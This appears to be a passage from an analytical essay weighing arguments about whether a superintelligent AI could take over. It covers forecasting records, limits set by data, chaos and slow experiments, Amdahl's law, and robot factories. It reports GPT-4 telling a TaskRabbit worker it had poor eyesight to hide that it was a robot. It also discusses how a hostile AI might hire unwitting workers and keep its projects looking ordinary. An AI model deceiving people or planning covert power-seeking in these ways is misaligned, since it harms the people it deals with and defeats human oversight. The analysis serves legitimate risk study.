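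Professional forecasters were also too cautious. In a tournament of 169 people, superforecasters (people with a proven forecasting record) gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the other participants, who were experts in a relevant field, gave it 8.6 per cent. Across that question and three other tests of AI, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 per cent to what happened, and the experts gave 24.6 per cent.

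The best-known forecasting success among people who worry about AI is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, about how AI would develop up to 2026. Williams says it has "held up surprisingly well". It deserves credit, but it is a single forecast, and people remember it because it did well.

Others on the worried side have made wrong predictions. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* reviews old papers, blog posts and mailing lists, and judges Yudkowsky's record to be worse than expected, with a series of dramatic and confident beliefs about technology. Forecasters can also overestimate AI capabilities. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that forecasters who saw a best score of 72 per cent on a programming test expected about 90 per cent by the end of the year, but the actual figure was nearer 80.

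Overall, people who expected rapid progress in capabilities have a better record than those who doubted it. This should make everyone take the first premise of the takeover argument, that machines can far exceed human intelligence, more seriously. Suppose that someone gave a 10 per cent chance to superintelligence arriving by some date, and a 20 per cent chance that it could overrule humanity if it did. The combined chance is 2 per cent. If the enthusiasts' record persuades this person to raise the first figure to 60 per cent, the combined chance rises to 12 per cent, but the second figure, which is the subject of the power claim, has not changed. A sceptic like Williams, who expects AI to keep improving but to gain less power from it than the enthusiasts think, would have predicted the same test scores.

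The tournament supports this separation. Its organisers hoped that accuracy on short-term questions would show whose views on long-term dangers to trust, but they found almost no correlation between that accuracy and those views. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. So forecasters may need to do little more than extend a trend to build a good record on AI benchmarks, and they can't use that method for takeovers because there is no trend to extend.

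The same forecasters made the opposite mistake about physical technology. For 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the real cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines to remove 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the experts expected 600,000, but the machines removed about 10,000. These are only two technologies, and neither had a superintelligence working on it. Still, they are a reason not to assume that someone who was right about how fast software would improve will also be right about how fast the physical world can change.

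Forecasts that bear on power would have to be about contests in which an AI tries to get something and people who know this try to stop it. For example, a forecaster could ask whether an AI running a business could keep its suppliers after a court ordered them to stop dealing with it. None of the 38 tournament questions that could be scored so far was about such a contest.

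## What thinking cannot find out without data and experiments

Suppose the sped-up Einstein from the debate with Pinker asks a human physicist to run a month-long experiment. At a thousand times human speed, the wait would feel like 83 years. Aaronson allowed for such waits in the thought experiment, and Pinker used them in his reply. Particle accelerators, space probes and clinical trials produce data "at a rate set by the world", he wrote, so speeding up scientists a thousandfold would not speed up science a thousandfold. The first half of the practical-constraints argument is that an AI has to find out what the world is like before it can change it, and cannot do so by thinking alone.

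Kevin Kelly criticises "thinkism" in The Technium, arguing that no mind could discover how the human body works by reading all the existing scientific literature and thinking about it. He adds that even physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

A superintelligence might run its experiments in simulation instead. Kelly replies that a simulation can run faster than the real process only by leaving something out, and that checking whether the omission matters takes as long as the real process. Some omissions are harmless. Astronomers can ignore the Moon's mountains when they calculate the dates of eclipses centuries ahead, and they know this because they have a long record of eclipses to check against. Nobody has a comparable record for everything that happens in a human cell. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up discovery significantly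 and that simulations will help researchers choose promising paths, but he denies that the discoveries will be instant.

### Four ways to predict better

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, turns this objection into a formal argument against an intelligence explosion. It starts from Bostrom's model, in which intelligence I grows at the rate

dI/dt = O/R,

where O is the effort that goes into improving the system and R is its resistance to improvement. If O rises in step with intelligence and R stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if R also rises in step with intelligence, growth settles down to a steady rate and nothing explodes.

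To find out how R might behave, Benthall looks at prediction, a skill that almost any plan requires. An ideal predictor would follow Bayes' rule,

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D),

which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D. Such a predictor could improve in four ways. It could calculate more accurately, but not better than perfectly. It could calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It could start with better prior beliefs, P(H), but it has no intelligent way to choose them without evidence. Or it could get better data, which has no known ceiling but requires contact with the outside world.

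Bayes' rule also shows why thought cannot replace evidence. If two theories predict the available data equally well, P(D|H) is the same for both, so the data cannot change which theory is more probable, however long anyone thinks about it.

Benthall acknowledges that this argument against an intelligence explosion is not decisive. The limit on what reasoning can achieve may be far above current abilities. For example, an exact Bayesian calculation over every plausible theory of the economy is far beyond any computer, so even the best reasoners today could do much more with the data they have. But the argument does show that a self-improving AI would need hardware and data from outside.

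### Chaos

Better data sometimes helps very little. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather using a printout that gave one number as 0.506 instead of 0.506127. The new run followed the old one for a while, then diverged until the two no longer resembled each other.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow roughly exponentially. An initial error δ becomes δe^(λt) after a time t, where λ measures how fast the system amplifies errors. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches the largest size that the forecaster can tolerate, which happens after a time

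T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error).

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. If meteorologists measured the starting conditions a million times more precisely, the error would need about 20 more doublings to reach the same size, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. That would extend the forecast by about 40 days. Another 40 days would take another millionfold improvement.

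A more intelligent forecaster could correct mistakes in the model and get more out of each measurement, but could not change λ, which depends on the weather. The real atmosphere is even harder to predict than the formula implies, because errors in small features such as clouds grow faster than errors in large ones. Many meteorologists put the limit for detailed forecasts at about two weeks. A Lawfare article on AI prediction quotes Lorenz's conclusion that "precise, very-long-range forecasting would seem to be nonexistent" and argues that human affairs are unpredictable too, because the same present can lead to different futures.

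How much chaos matters depends on what the AI needs to know. The orbits of the planets are also chaotic, but errors in forecasting them take millions of years to grow, which is why eclipses are so predictable. Nobody has measured how fast such errors grow in politics. Still, a takeover plan fails the test for magic if it relies on knowing what a particular general will say at a meeting in three years' time, because the AI could not have that information, but it may pass if it relies only on the general's habits.

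### Irreducible error and the forecasting contests

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this kind of limit applies to other tasks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say some tasks have a high "irreducible error", caused by randomness in the events themselves, and that human performance is already close to the limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

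The Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts, helps to make this precise. It is the squared difference between the probability that a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Only the second term depends on the forecaster. If p is 0.7, a forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect a score of 0.22, while one who says 70 per cent, the best possible forecast, can expect 0.21. On questions like this, a superintelligence could improve on the first forecaster's expected score by at most 0.01.

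But p depends on what the forecaster can observe. A coin toss is random to a person calling heads or tails, but much less so to a machine that can film the coin leaving the thumb. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from 2026, objects that people cannot tell how random the world is with their limited understanding. The randomness they see may come from the limits of that understanding.

Contests between AI systems and expert forecasters offer some evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported in late 2025 that the best model on its benchmark, ForecastBench, had a Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026 the gap had almost closed, and the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems, including one from Cassi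 AI, statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares the latest AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The institute lists this among its caveats, and planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn. Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and that the forecasters see the market price. Of the 527 forecasters that the benchmark had tested by 11 August, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none reliably beat it. A system could therefore have done very well on these questions by copying the price.

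The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a live contest, which avoids the problem of old human forecasts. In the second quarter of 2025, its professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 20 points per question. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the lead has shrunk to 0.26 points, which could easily be chance, though four of the ten professionals still finished above every individual bot. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he withdrew this claim in August 2026 in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

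Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because the bots have caught up with the professionals but not overtaken them. If irreducible error stops people from doing better, the bots should stop improving at about this level. If the bots gain as much in the next year as in the last, the prediction will fail. Even a tie would give AI a practical advantage, though, because ten professionals can work on only a few questions at a time and an AI system can work on thousands.

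### Problems with too many possibilities

Some problems are hard even for someone who has all the facts. A salesperson who wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities has about 60 million billion routes to choose from, and every extra city multiplies the number. Nobody knows a method that is guaranteed to find the shortest route quickly for any large set of cities, and most computer scientists think none exists.

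In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) uses this kind of explosion of possibilities to argue against scenarios of existential risk. Real situations involve so many interacting variables that no physically possible computer could evaluate all the outcomes. So no AI could calculate a complete utility function, a formula that scores every possible state of the world. Heylighen concludes that the story of an AI that seeks power because power serves almost any goal does not apply to real minds. But people face the same explosion, and some have still pursued power very effectively. They ignore most of the possibilities, and an AI could do the same.

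When computer scientists call a problem intractable, they usually mean that no method can solve every large case exactly in a reasonable time. A method may still solve most of the cases that come up, or find an answer within 1 per cent of the best. In 2006 a team of mathematicians found the shortest tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved that it was the shortest, although the number of possible tours has more than 380,000 digits.

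Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that the time needed to play chess perfectly grows exponentially with the size of the board. The chess program Stockfish still beats every human, because it only has to play better than its opponent.

Many claims that a problem is hard also lack a proof. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the most widely used assumptions in the field until an Anthropic model refuted it in October 2026. A method that is faster in theory can still be too slow to use, but sceptics should now be more careful about basing an argument on a problem that only seems hard. Hard problems protect people best when they can choose the hard cases themselves, as designers of secret codes try to do.

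### Experiments that take their own time

In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a Covid-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome. They were that fast partly because of years of experiments on related viruses. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. In the main trial, 30,000 volunteers received either the vaccine or a placebo, and the researchers waited for some to fall ill. In the trial's final analysis, 185 people in the placebo group had caught the disease and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 94 per cent of cases. A superintelligent designer could have saved a few days at the start but would still have had to wait for volunteers to fall ill.

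More volunteers would have shortened the wait, since twice as many people produce the same number of infections in about half the time. But no number of volunteers could have shortened the four weeks between the two doses, or shown in 2020 whether protection would last three years.

Doctors try to shorten such trials by measuring something that changes sooner, but this can mislead them. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats. Their reasoning was sensible, because patients with these irregularities were more likely to die suddenly, and the drugs did suppress them. But a trial published in 1989 found that patients taking either of two such drugs died more than twice as often as patients taking a placebo.

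Narayanan and Kapoor add that societies limit experiments on people, from drug tests to economic policy, and should continue to do so. They contrast AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because each round of learning on real roads had to be safe. A hostile AI might ignore safety and consent, but it would still need access to people, and experiments on them would be hard to hide.

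Drug trials, however, are a poor guide to how quickly someone could prepare an attack. A new medicine has to be tested, often over many years, to make sure it helps patients without harming them, and someone who wants to cause harm can skip most of that testing. Experiments would still slow such a person down, but probably less than they slow a drug company.

Slow experiments delay progress more when each one has to build on the last. In the models that Ord studies, growth faster than exponential would probably end once rounds of improvement could get no shorter. If every new generation of AI required a three-month test, there could be only four generations a year, however capable each one was. AIs might find ways to shorten the test, but they would have to learn which parts they could safely leave out.

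### How much existing data can reveal

All this assumes that people have already learned most of what their data can teach them. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) challenges that assumption. In a world where the average IQ is 140 by our standards, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit a second. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits. Humanity's best minds have ten years to study the pattern before the next one arrives. They work out that each pattern is a picture from a universe with different dimensions, and after a few pictures they know much of its physics. The senders are slow and rather stupid aliens who never suspect how much the humans have learned.

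Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of data cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But he thinks humans learn far less from data than this limit allows. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis, though perhaps not its leading one, by the third frame of video of a falling apple.

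The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023) that no webcam could detect the gravitational attraction between two apples, because a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. A video of two apples falling side by side even seems to count against Newton, since they move towards the ground and not towards each other. To explain this with Newton's theory, the viewer would have to suppose that an enormous mass lies out of sight. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground pulls on everything, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

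To measure gravity between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed heavy lead balls, a delicate balance and a case to keep out draughts. Evidence for general relativity came from centuries of observations of Mercury and from photographs of a solar eclipse. More frames of the apple would soon stop helping, because once the viewer knows how fast the apple accelerates, the next thousand mostly repeat that information. As a trick on readers, titotal had used computer graphics for the post's pictures of an apple and some grass, and the software that made them contained neither Newton's law nor Einstein's.

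titotal is right that nobody could establish general relativity from those frames, but Yudkowsky's literal claim was weaker. Einstein's own path to the theory began with the thought that a person in a closed box could not tell gravity from acceleration, which is close to titotal's spaceship. A superintelligence might well have that thought, along with a great many others that fit the apple equally well. It could not build anything useful on the right one until it knew which one was right. The humans in Yudkowsky's story face the same problem when they want to act. Before they build anything in the aliens' world, they get onto the aliens' internet, read reports of the aliens' experiments and send orders to the aliens' laboratories.

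A real AI would start with far more than three frames, as titotal also says. It could read most of the scientific literature, which may already contain the facts needed for important discoveries. On his podcast, Patel gave the example of a researcher who noticed that magnesium deficiency has effects in the brain similar to those of a migraine. The facts were already in print, but nobody had put them together. Doctors still had to test whether magnesium helps, and their trials had mixed results.

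Protein structure prediction is the best example of how much more a machine can get out of existing data. A protein is a chain that folds into a complicated shape, and biologists had tried for decades to predict that shape from the sequence of the chain's parts. *AI is Not Normal Technology* points out that human methods had stalled at about 40 per cent accuracy when DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90, so 40 per cent was not an irreducible limit. Proponents can fairly say that the data contained far more than people had found in it. But AlphaFold learned from a public database of some 170,000 structures, which experimenters had spent half a century collecting, and this supports the sceptics' point that its success depended on earlier experiments.

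Past data can also mislead in ways that are hard to detect from the data alone. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well on old hospital records but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually meant the doctor had spotted the problem first.

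### Choosing experiments better

Suppose that one of a thousand bottles contains poison, and that a test for it takes a month. Testing the bottles one at a time could take 83 years. Testing a mixture of drops from half the bottles, then repeating this with whichever half contains the poison, takes ten months. A faster method is to give every bottle a different ten-digit binary number and prepare ten mixtures, one for each digit position, each containing a drop from every bottle with a 1 in that position. A mixture tests positive only if the poisoned bottle has a 1 in that position, so running all ten tests at once identifies the bottle in one month.

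So good planning can shorten the testing from 83 years to a month, but no further. The plan also depends on knowing in advance that exactly one bottle is poisoned and that a single drop is enough to detect the poison. Researchers often don't know what the possible answers are, and have to do one experiment to find out which to do next.

Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo both defended this kind of planning on Patel's podcast. Alexander called the skill "research taste", meaning a sense of which of a thousand possible experiments is worth doing. He said that the drug Ozempic grew out of research on the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, and suggested that AIs might find more such drugs by systematically examining every biological molecule. Kokotajlo argued that a superintelligence would need "less doing to achieve the same amount of learning". Patel thought that much of technological history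 was less orderly, and that inventors such as Thomas Newcomen and James Watt had developed the steam engine by tinkering, without a plan.

*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) makes the more modest argument that even where physical experiments limit the speed of research, an AI can compare earlier results with far more hypotheses than any person could, and use them to design a more informative next experiment. This would save time in almost any field, but nobody has measured how many experiments a superintelligence could do without, and the number probably differs greatly between fields such as materials science and the study of ageing.

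### Where ideas were the bottleneck

If the need for experiments limits AI, it should advance fastest in fields that don't need them, such as mathematics, where people can check a proof without a laboratory and computers often can too. The record of 2026 fits this well. AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, solved the Navier–Stokes problem and refuted several central assumptions about what computers can do quickly. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that the Riemann proof extends to a more general version of the hypothesis, and that people working without AI announced their own proof of that version on the same day.

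These results should still worry sceptics who thought that machines would run out of ideas, because they show that a shortage of thinking was holding some fields back. Much of software is similar, since a programmer can test a change in seconds. A takeover plan that stayed inside computers would therefore face fewer delays from gathering data and running experiments than one that required new biology.

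In laboratory science, more ideas may only lengthen the queue of experiments, because testing becomes the bottleneck. Suppose a laboratory can run ten experiments a month and its scientists think of ten worth running. If AI raises the number of good ideas to thirty a month, the laboratory still runs ten, and the backlog grows by twenty every month.

The extra ideas would help, because the scientists could test the best ten of thirty. But they would not learn three times as much unless they could also run more experiments, or faster ones. AIs might help with that too if they ran the laboratories themselves.

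### Power without omniscience

Kokotajlo told Patel that the takeover in *AI 2027* depends on AIs no longer needing people, not on tiny self-replicating machines or other exotic technology, which he could accept might take a century. Much of the argument about data and experiments concerns how fast an AI could master nature, but to overrule humanity, an AI would need to know only enough to get its way. Human rulers have always held power without understanding cells or being able to forecast the weather a month ahead.

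An agent also does not have to predict everything it deals with. A ship's captain cannot forecast the wind for a whole voyage, but can still reach port by adjusting the sails as the wind changes. An AI could likewise handle chaos and bad forecasts by acting, watching what happens and trying again. Its plans would then depend far less on magic, but they would be harder to keep secret because people would be able to see some of its mistakes.

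## What slows the step from thinking to power

An AI that learns by acting needs machines, energy and money, as well as people who will do what it asks or robots that can replace them. The second half of the practical-constraints argument is that intelligence supplies none of these, so a system could work out exactly how to do something and still be unable to do it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* depends on this distinction between capability and power. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but people would lose control only if capable systems acquired great power and then used it against human interests. They think those who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing AI systems from acquiring such power, and so focus on alignment, which means getting the systems to pursue the aims their developers or users intend. Narayanan and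 Kapoor instead consider alignment unreliable and think society can limit how much power AI systems get.

Like Henrich, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the growth of human power to knowledge and tools, not better brains. AI is another tool, so they think the relevant comparison is between AI acting alone and people using AI. That comparison is fair where people can judge the advice they get. But in chess, as they concede, a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the engine. If running a company or an army became like that, the people using AI would mostly be passing on its decisions.

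### How quickly people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. Their favourite comparison is electricity, which took decades to transform industry. At first, factory owners only replaced the steam engine with an electric motor, and they gained little. The large gains came about 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had rebuilt their factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

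Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in the same way. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor also helped catalogue about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because newer ones are harder to check.

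The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that the boldest adopters set the pace. The paper cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without any formal decision by their hospitals, and another which found that AI use among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Hours of use are a poor measure of influence, since an official could get a tariff formula from a chatbot in a few minutes. (Press reports in 2025 suggested that this had happened in the White House, but the government denied it.) In the group's scenario, the adopters who matter most are the AI companies, the government and the armed forces, none of which has to wait for the rest of the economy to reorganise.

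Software is the best place to look for evidence, because programmers adopted AI early. In September 2026 Narayanan noted that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, but they release software only moderately faster. He had explained why in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference. Coding was perhaps a third of the work, and people still have to find out what customers want and understand the finished product well enough to answer for it. Even Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks acquaintances at Anthropic are very wrong to expect society to rebuild its institutions within a year or two, because "the human bottlenecks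 are slow".

Unreliability also slows the step from thinking to power. Narayanan's team tested models that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70 per cent accuracy might always succeed at the same 70 per cent of tasks, and a company could safely give it those. But if it fails at any task three times in ten, without warning, nobody can leave it to do anything important unsupervised.

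*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. Unlike an electric motor, an AI might help to plan its own adoption. The evidence from software does not settle whether it will, but it suggests that the two sides are measuring different things, productivity and access. Productivity depends on reorganisation, which has been slow, while access can come much sooner. An AI agent that holds the passwords to a company's servers could misuse them whether or not it has made the company more productive.

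### Amodei's limiting factors

Some people who expect extraordinary AI soon also take these constraints seriously. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from one more unit of an input. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from more pilots. Amodei suggests considering the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking what else a task requires and how much adding intelligence would help when those things are scarce.

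He names five limiting factors:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells divide and machines run at their own pace;
- the need for data, as in particle physics;
- the complexity of some systems, which makes them chaotic or otherwise unpredictable;
- constraints from humans, including laws, habits and people's reluctance to change;
- the laws of physics.

He imagines an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. He calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought in 2024 that it might arrive as early as 2026. He doubts that it would transform the world in days, but expects it to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. In his view, limiting factors would restrict the AI heavily at first, but it would get around more of them over time. For example, it might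 learn from cells in a dish what researchers now learn from animal tests, though it could never get around the laws of physics.

A critic cannot use Amodei's list unchanged to argue against the risk of takeover, because the essay is about an AI that respects the law. A hostile AI would not respect regulations or consent, so the fourth factor would slow it less, except where people noticed and resisted. The other four would slow it as much as they would a friendly AI.

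### Amdahl's law

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out why adding processors to a computer brings disappointing gains. Some parts of a program have to run one after another, and extra processors do nothing for them. If a share p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. The formula applies equally to a research project in which AI speeds up the thinking but not the waiting.

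| Share of the project that is waiting | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A tenth | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| A hundredth | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The first row fits Narayanan's estimate for software. If coding is a third of the work, even instant coding makes the whole only one and a half times faster. The law would also give Amodei's forecast for biology, about ten times faster, if a tenth of the work could not be sped up and the rest became instant. But he reached that figure by asking how much more often great discoveries might happen.

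Even a tenfold gain would turn a ten-year weapons programme into a one-year one. The table also shows that once thinking is a thousand times faster, speeding it up further barely helps, but cutting the waiting from a tenth of the project to a hundredth makes the whole project nine times faster. This is a reason for sceptics to be cautious, because a clever planner would concentrate on reducing the waiting. The AI Futures Project points out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, so most of the two decades that self-driving cars needed were due to the machines' inefficient learning rather than the time the task requires.

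Amdahl's law also assumes that the job stays the same size. In 1988 John Gustafson, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, reported speed-ups of more than a thousandfold on a machine with 1,024 processors. His team had given the machine larger problems, in which the part that had to be done in sequence was a tiny share of the whole. An AI could similarly run a thousand projects while it waits for the first to finish. This helps a great deal when any one success is enough, but much less when a particular factory must be ready by a deadline.

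### Whether research needs more than researchers

If AI could improve itself just by thinking, it might put off dealing with factories and officials until it was vastly more capable. In one model that Ord examines, AI research labour is CA, where C is computing power and A is how efficiently AI systems use it. With a fixed stock of chips, A grows at a rate proportional to A^(1+λ−β), where λ reflects how much extra researchers help and β reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find. If λ is larger than β, A grows faster than exponentially even without new chips.

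This model uses computing power only to run the researchers. They also need it for experiments, because the usual way to find out whether a training method works is to train a model with it. A common formula for output from two inputs allows for this:

Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where C is now the computing power for experiments, L is research labour and ρ reflects how easily one can replace the other. Suppose that C stays at 1 while L rises from 1 to 1,000. If ρ is −1, the two inputs are poor substitutes and output merely doubles, exactly as in Amdahl's law with half the project waiting. If ρ is ½, they are good substitutes and output rises 266-fold.

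So much depends on the value of ρ, which nobody knows. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it in 2025 from a decade of data on four AI companies. One version of their model implied that computing power and labour substitute well for each other, but another, which allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models, implied that they do not.

In August 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published two case studies under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Narayanan does not rely on this finding, and accepted a month later that AI could soon overcome the agents' weaknesses in judgement and creativity. Narayanan thinks the deeper problem is that researchers who all use similar models may end up with similar ideas, so that each publishes more while the field advances no faster.

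Ege Erdil of Mechanize debated these prospects with Daniel Kokotajlo in November 2026. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they disagreed mainly about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20 per cent and Kokotajlo at more than 50. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, while Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. In an earlier interview, recorded when Erdil was launching Mechanize, he told Patel that artificial general intelligence was still three decades away.

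Erdil is a sceptic who has thought hard about automation, and his company exists to bring it about, yet he still gives an explosion before 2029 a one-in-five chance. A real constraint of unknown size justifies a lower probability and a wider range of dates, but it does not justify treating the outcome as impossible, as people who cite bottlenecks often do. Both men agreed that society needs a sensible plan.

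Others doubt that the AI would need the outside world at all during this stage. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government exists within a year. In 2014 Christiano saw little reason to expect a decisive advantage without a very fast jump in capability. He now thinks that even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans very little chance of competing with it. This would require the AI to learn from simulations or text how to deal with people and machines it had never encountered. Narayanan's claim that the bottlenecks are external implies that simulations and text lack much of this knowledge.

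### The cat and the emus

Maciej Cegłowski's talk on superintelligence gives the example of Stephen Hawking trying to put his cat into a carrier. Hawking could know everything about cat behaviour, but if the cat refused, he could not make it go in. Cegłowski anticipates the complaint that this is unfair to a disabled man. He replies that an AI on a server would have no body, and would have to talk to people to get anything done.

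That last remark contains the solution, since Hawking had round-the-clock nursing care from 1985 and could have asked a nurse. Cegłowski adds that Einstein, who had the use of his arms, would have been scratched, but vets get unwilling cats into carriers every day with towels, food and practice. The example shows that a mind without hands depends on someone who has them, but it is little evidence of how hard such a person is to find.

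In other ways people are easier to influence than cats, because someone can offer them money or convince them that they are working for a respectable company. But people can also ask why someone wants a thing done, compare notes with each other and call the police.

The other example is the Australian army's failed campaign against emus. In November 1932 the army sent a major and two soldiers with machine guns to Western Australia, where some 20,000 of the birds were eating farmers' wheat. The emus scattered when the shooting started. The soldiers mounted a gun on a lorry, but the lorry could not keep up with the birds, and the ride was too rough for the gunner to fire. When the army withdrew in December, the major claimed 986 kills at about ten rounds each.

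Australians were far cleverer than the emus, but they had sent only three men against them. Two years later the state paid a bounty for dead emus, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 bounties in six months, nearly sixty times the army's total. Farmers also put up fences. On King Island and Kangaroo Island, where emus could not escape inland, settlers had wiped out the local kinds in the early nineteenth century without a military campaign.

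The emus on the mainland survived mostly because nobody wanted badly enough to get rid of them. Their survival is not reassuring if the AI is strongly motivated, as the takeover argument assumes. The war shows that a scattered opponent is hard to beat by force, and humans are scattered over the planet. But humans, unlike emus, depend on electricity grids, banking systems and regular deliveries of food.

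### Hired hands and robot factories

An AI could earn money by writing software or trading, and use it to hire people online. In a safety test in 2023, GPT-4 asked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Human testers operated the website for it, so the episode is weak evidence about what GPT-4 could have done alone, but it illustrates how little a worker may know about an employer.

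People will also build things without knowing what they are for. During the Second World War, tens of thousands of workers at Oak Ridge in Tennessee helped enrich uranium for a bomb that most of them had never heard of. Each had a small task, and those who watched the dials did not need to understand physics. So a project can need many workers without needing many people to agree to its purpose.

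Oak Ridge was possible, though, because a government could buy the land, pay for the plant and order everyone to keep quiet. An AI acting secretly could do none of this. Any contractor could become a witness, payments leave records, and a supplier may well question an order for a centrifuge even if it wouldn't question one for a website. Having to hire people doesn't stop such an AI, but it pushes the AI towards projects that look ordinary.

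Robots that build robots would eventually remove the need for human workers. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describe how this could happen in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). At first, AIs direct human workers, who might increase physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then take over all the work in factories, including building more factories. Davidson and Hadshar think these factories could double in number about once a year with today's physical technology. Much later, and much more speculatively, very small machines might double in number in days or weeks.

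A million robots that doubled in number every year would become a billion in ten years. That would be very fast by historical standards, since even the fastest-growing national economies have needed about seven years to double, but it would be slow enough for everyone to see it happening.

American factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, an average of one doubling a year. Yearly doubling is therefore believable for a single product under a determined government. But the aircraft factories took workers and aluminium from the rest of the economy, which did not double over the whole period. A robot economy would also have to double its mines, smelters, power stations and chip plants, and new chip plants usually take years to build. Whichever part was slowest to expand would limit how fast the whole economy could grow, unless the robots could do without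 it or build it faster.

The AI Futures Project accepts that robots and factories face more barriers than software does, though it expects AI to help overcome them. Erdil predicts that during 2027 AIs will be able to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. That is far less than running a mine would require. An AI that needed a robot economy before it could take over would probably have to wait several years, and until then it would depend on people to provide land and power and to approve plans.

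### Keeping control of what people hand over

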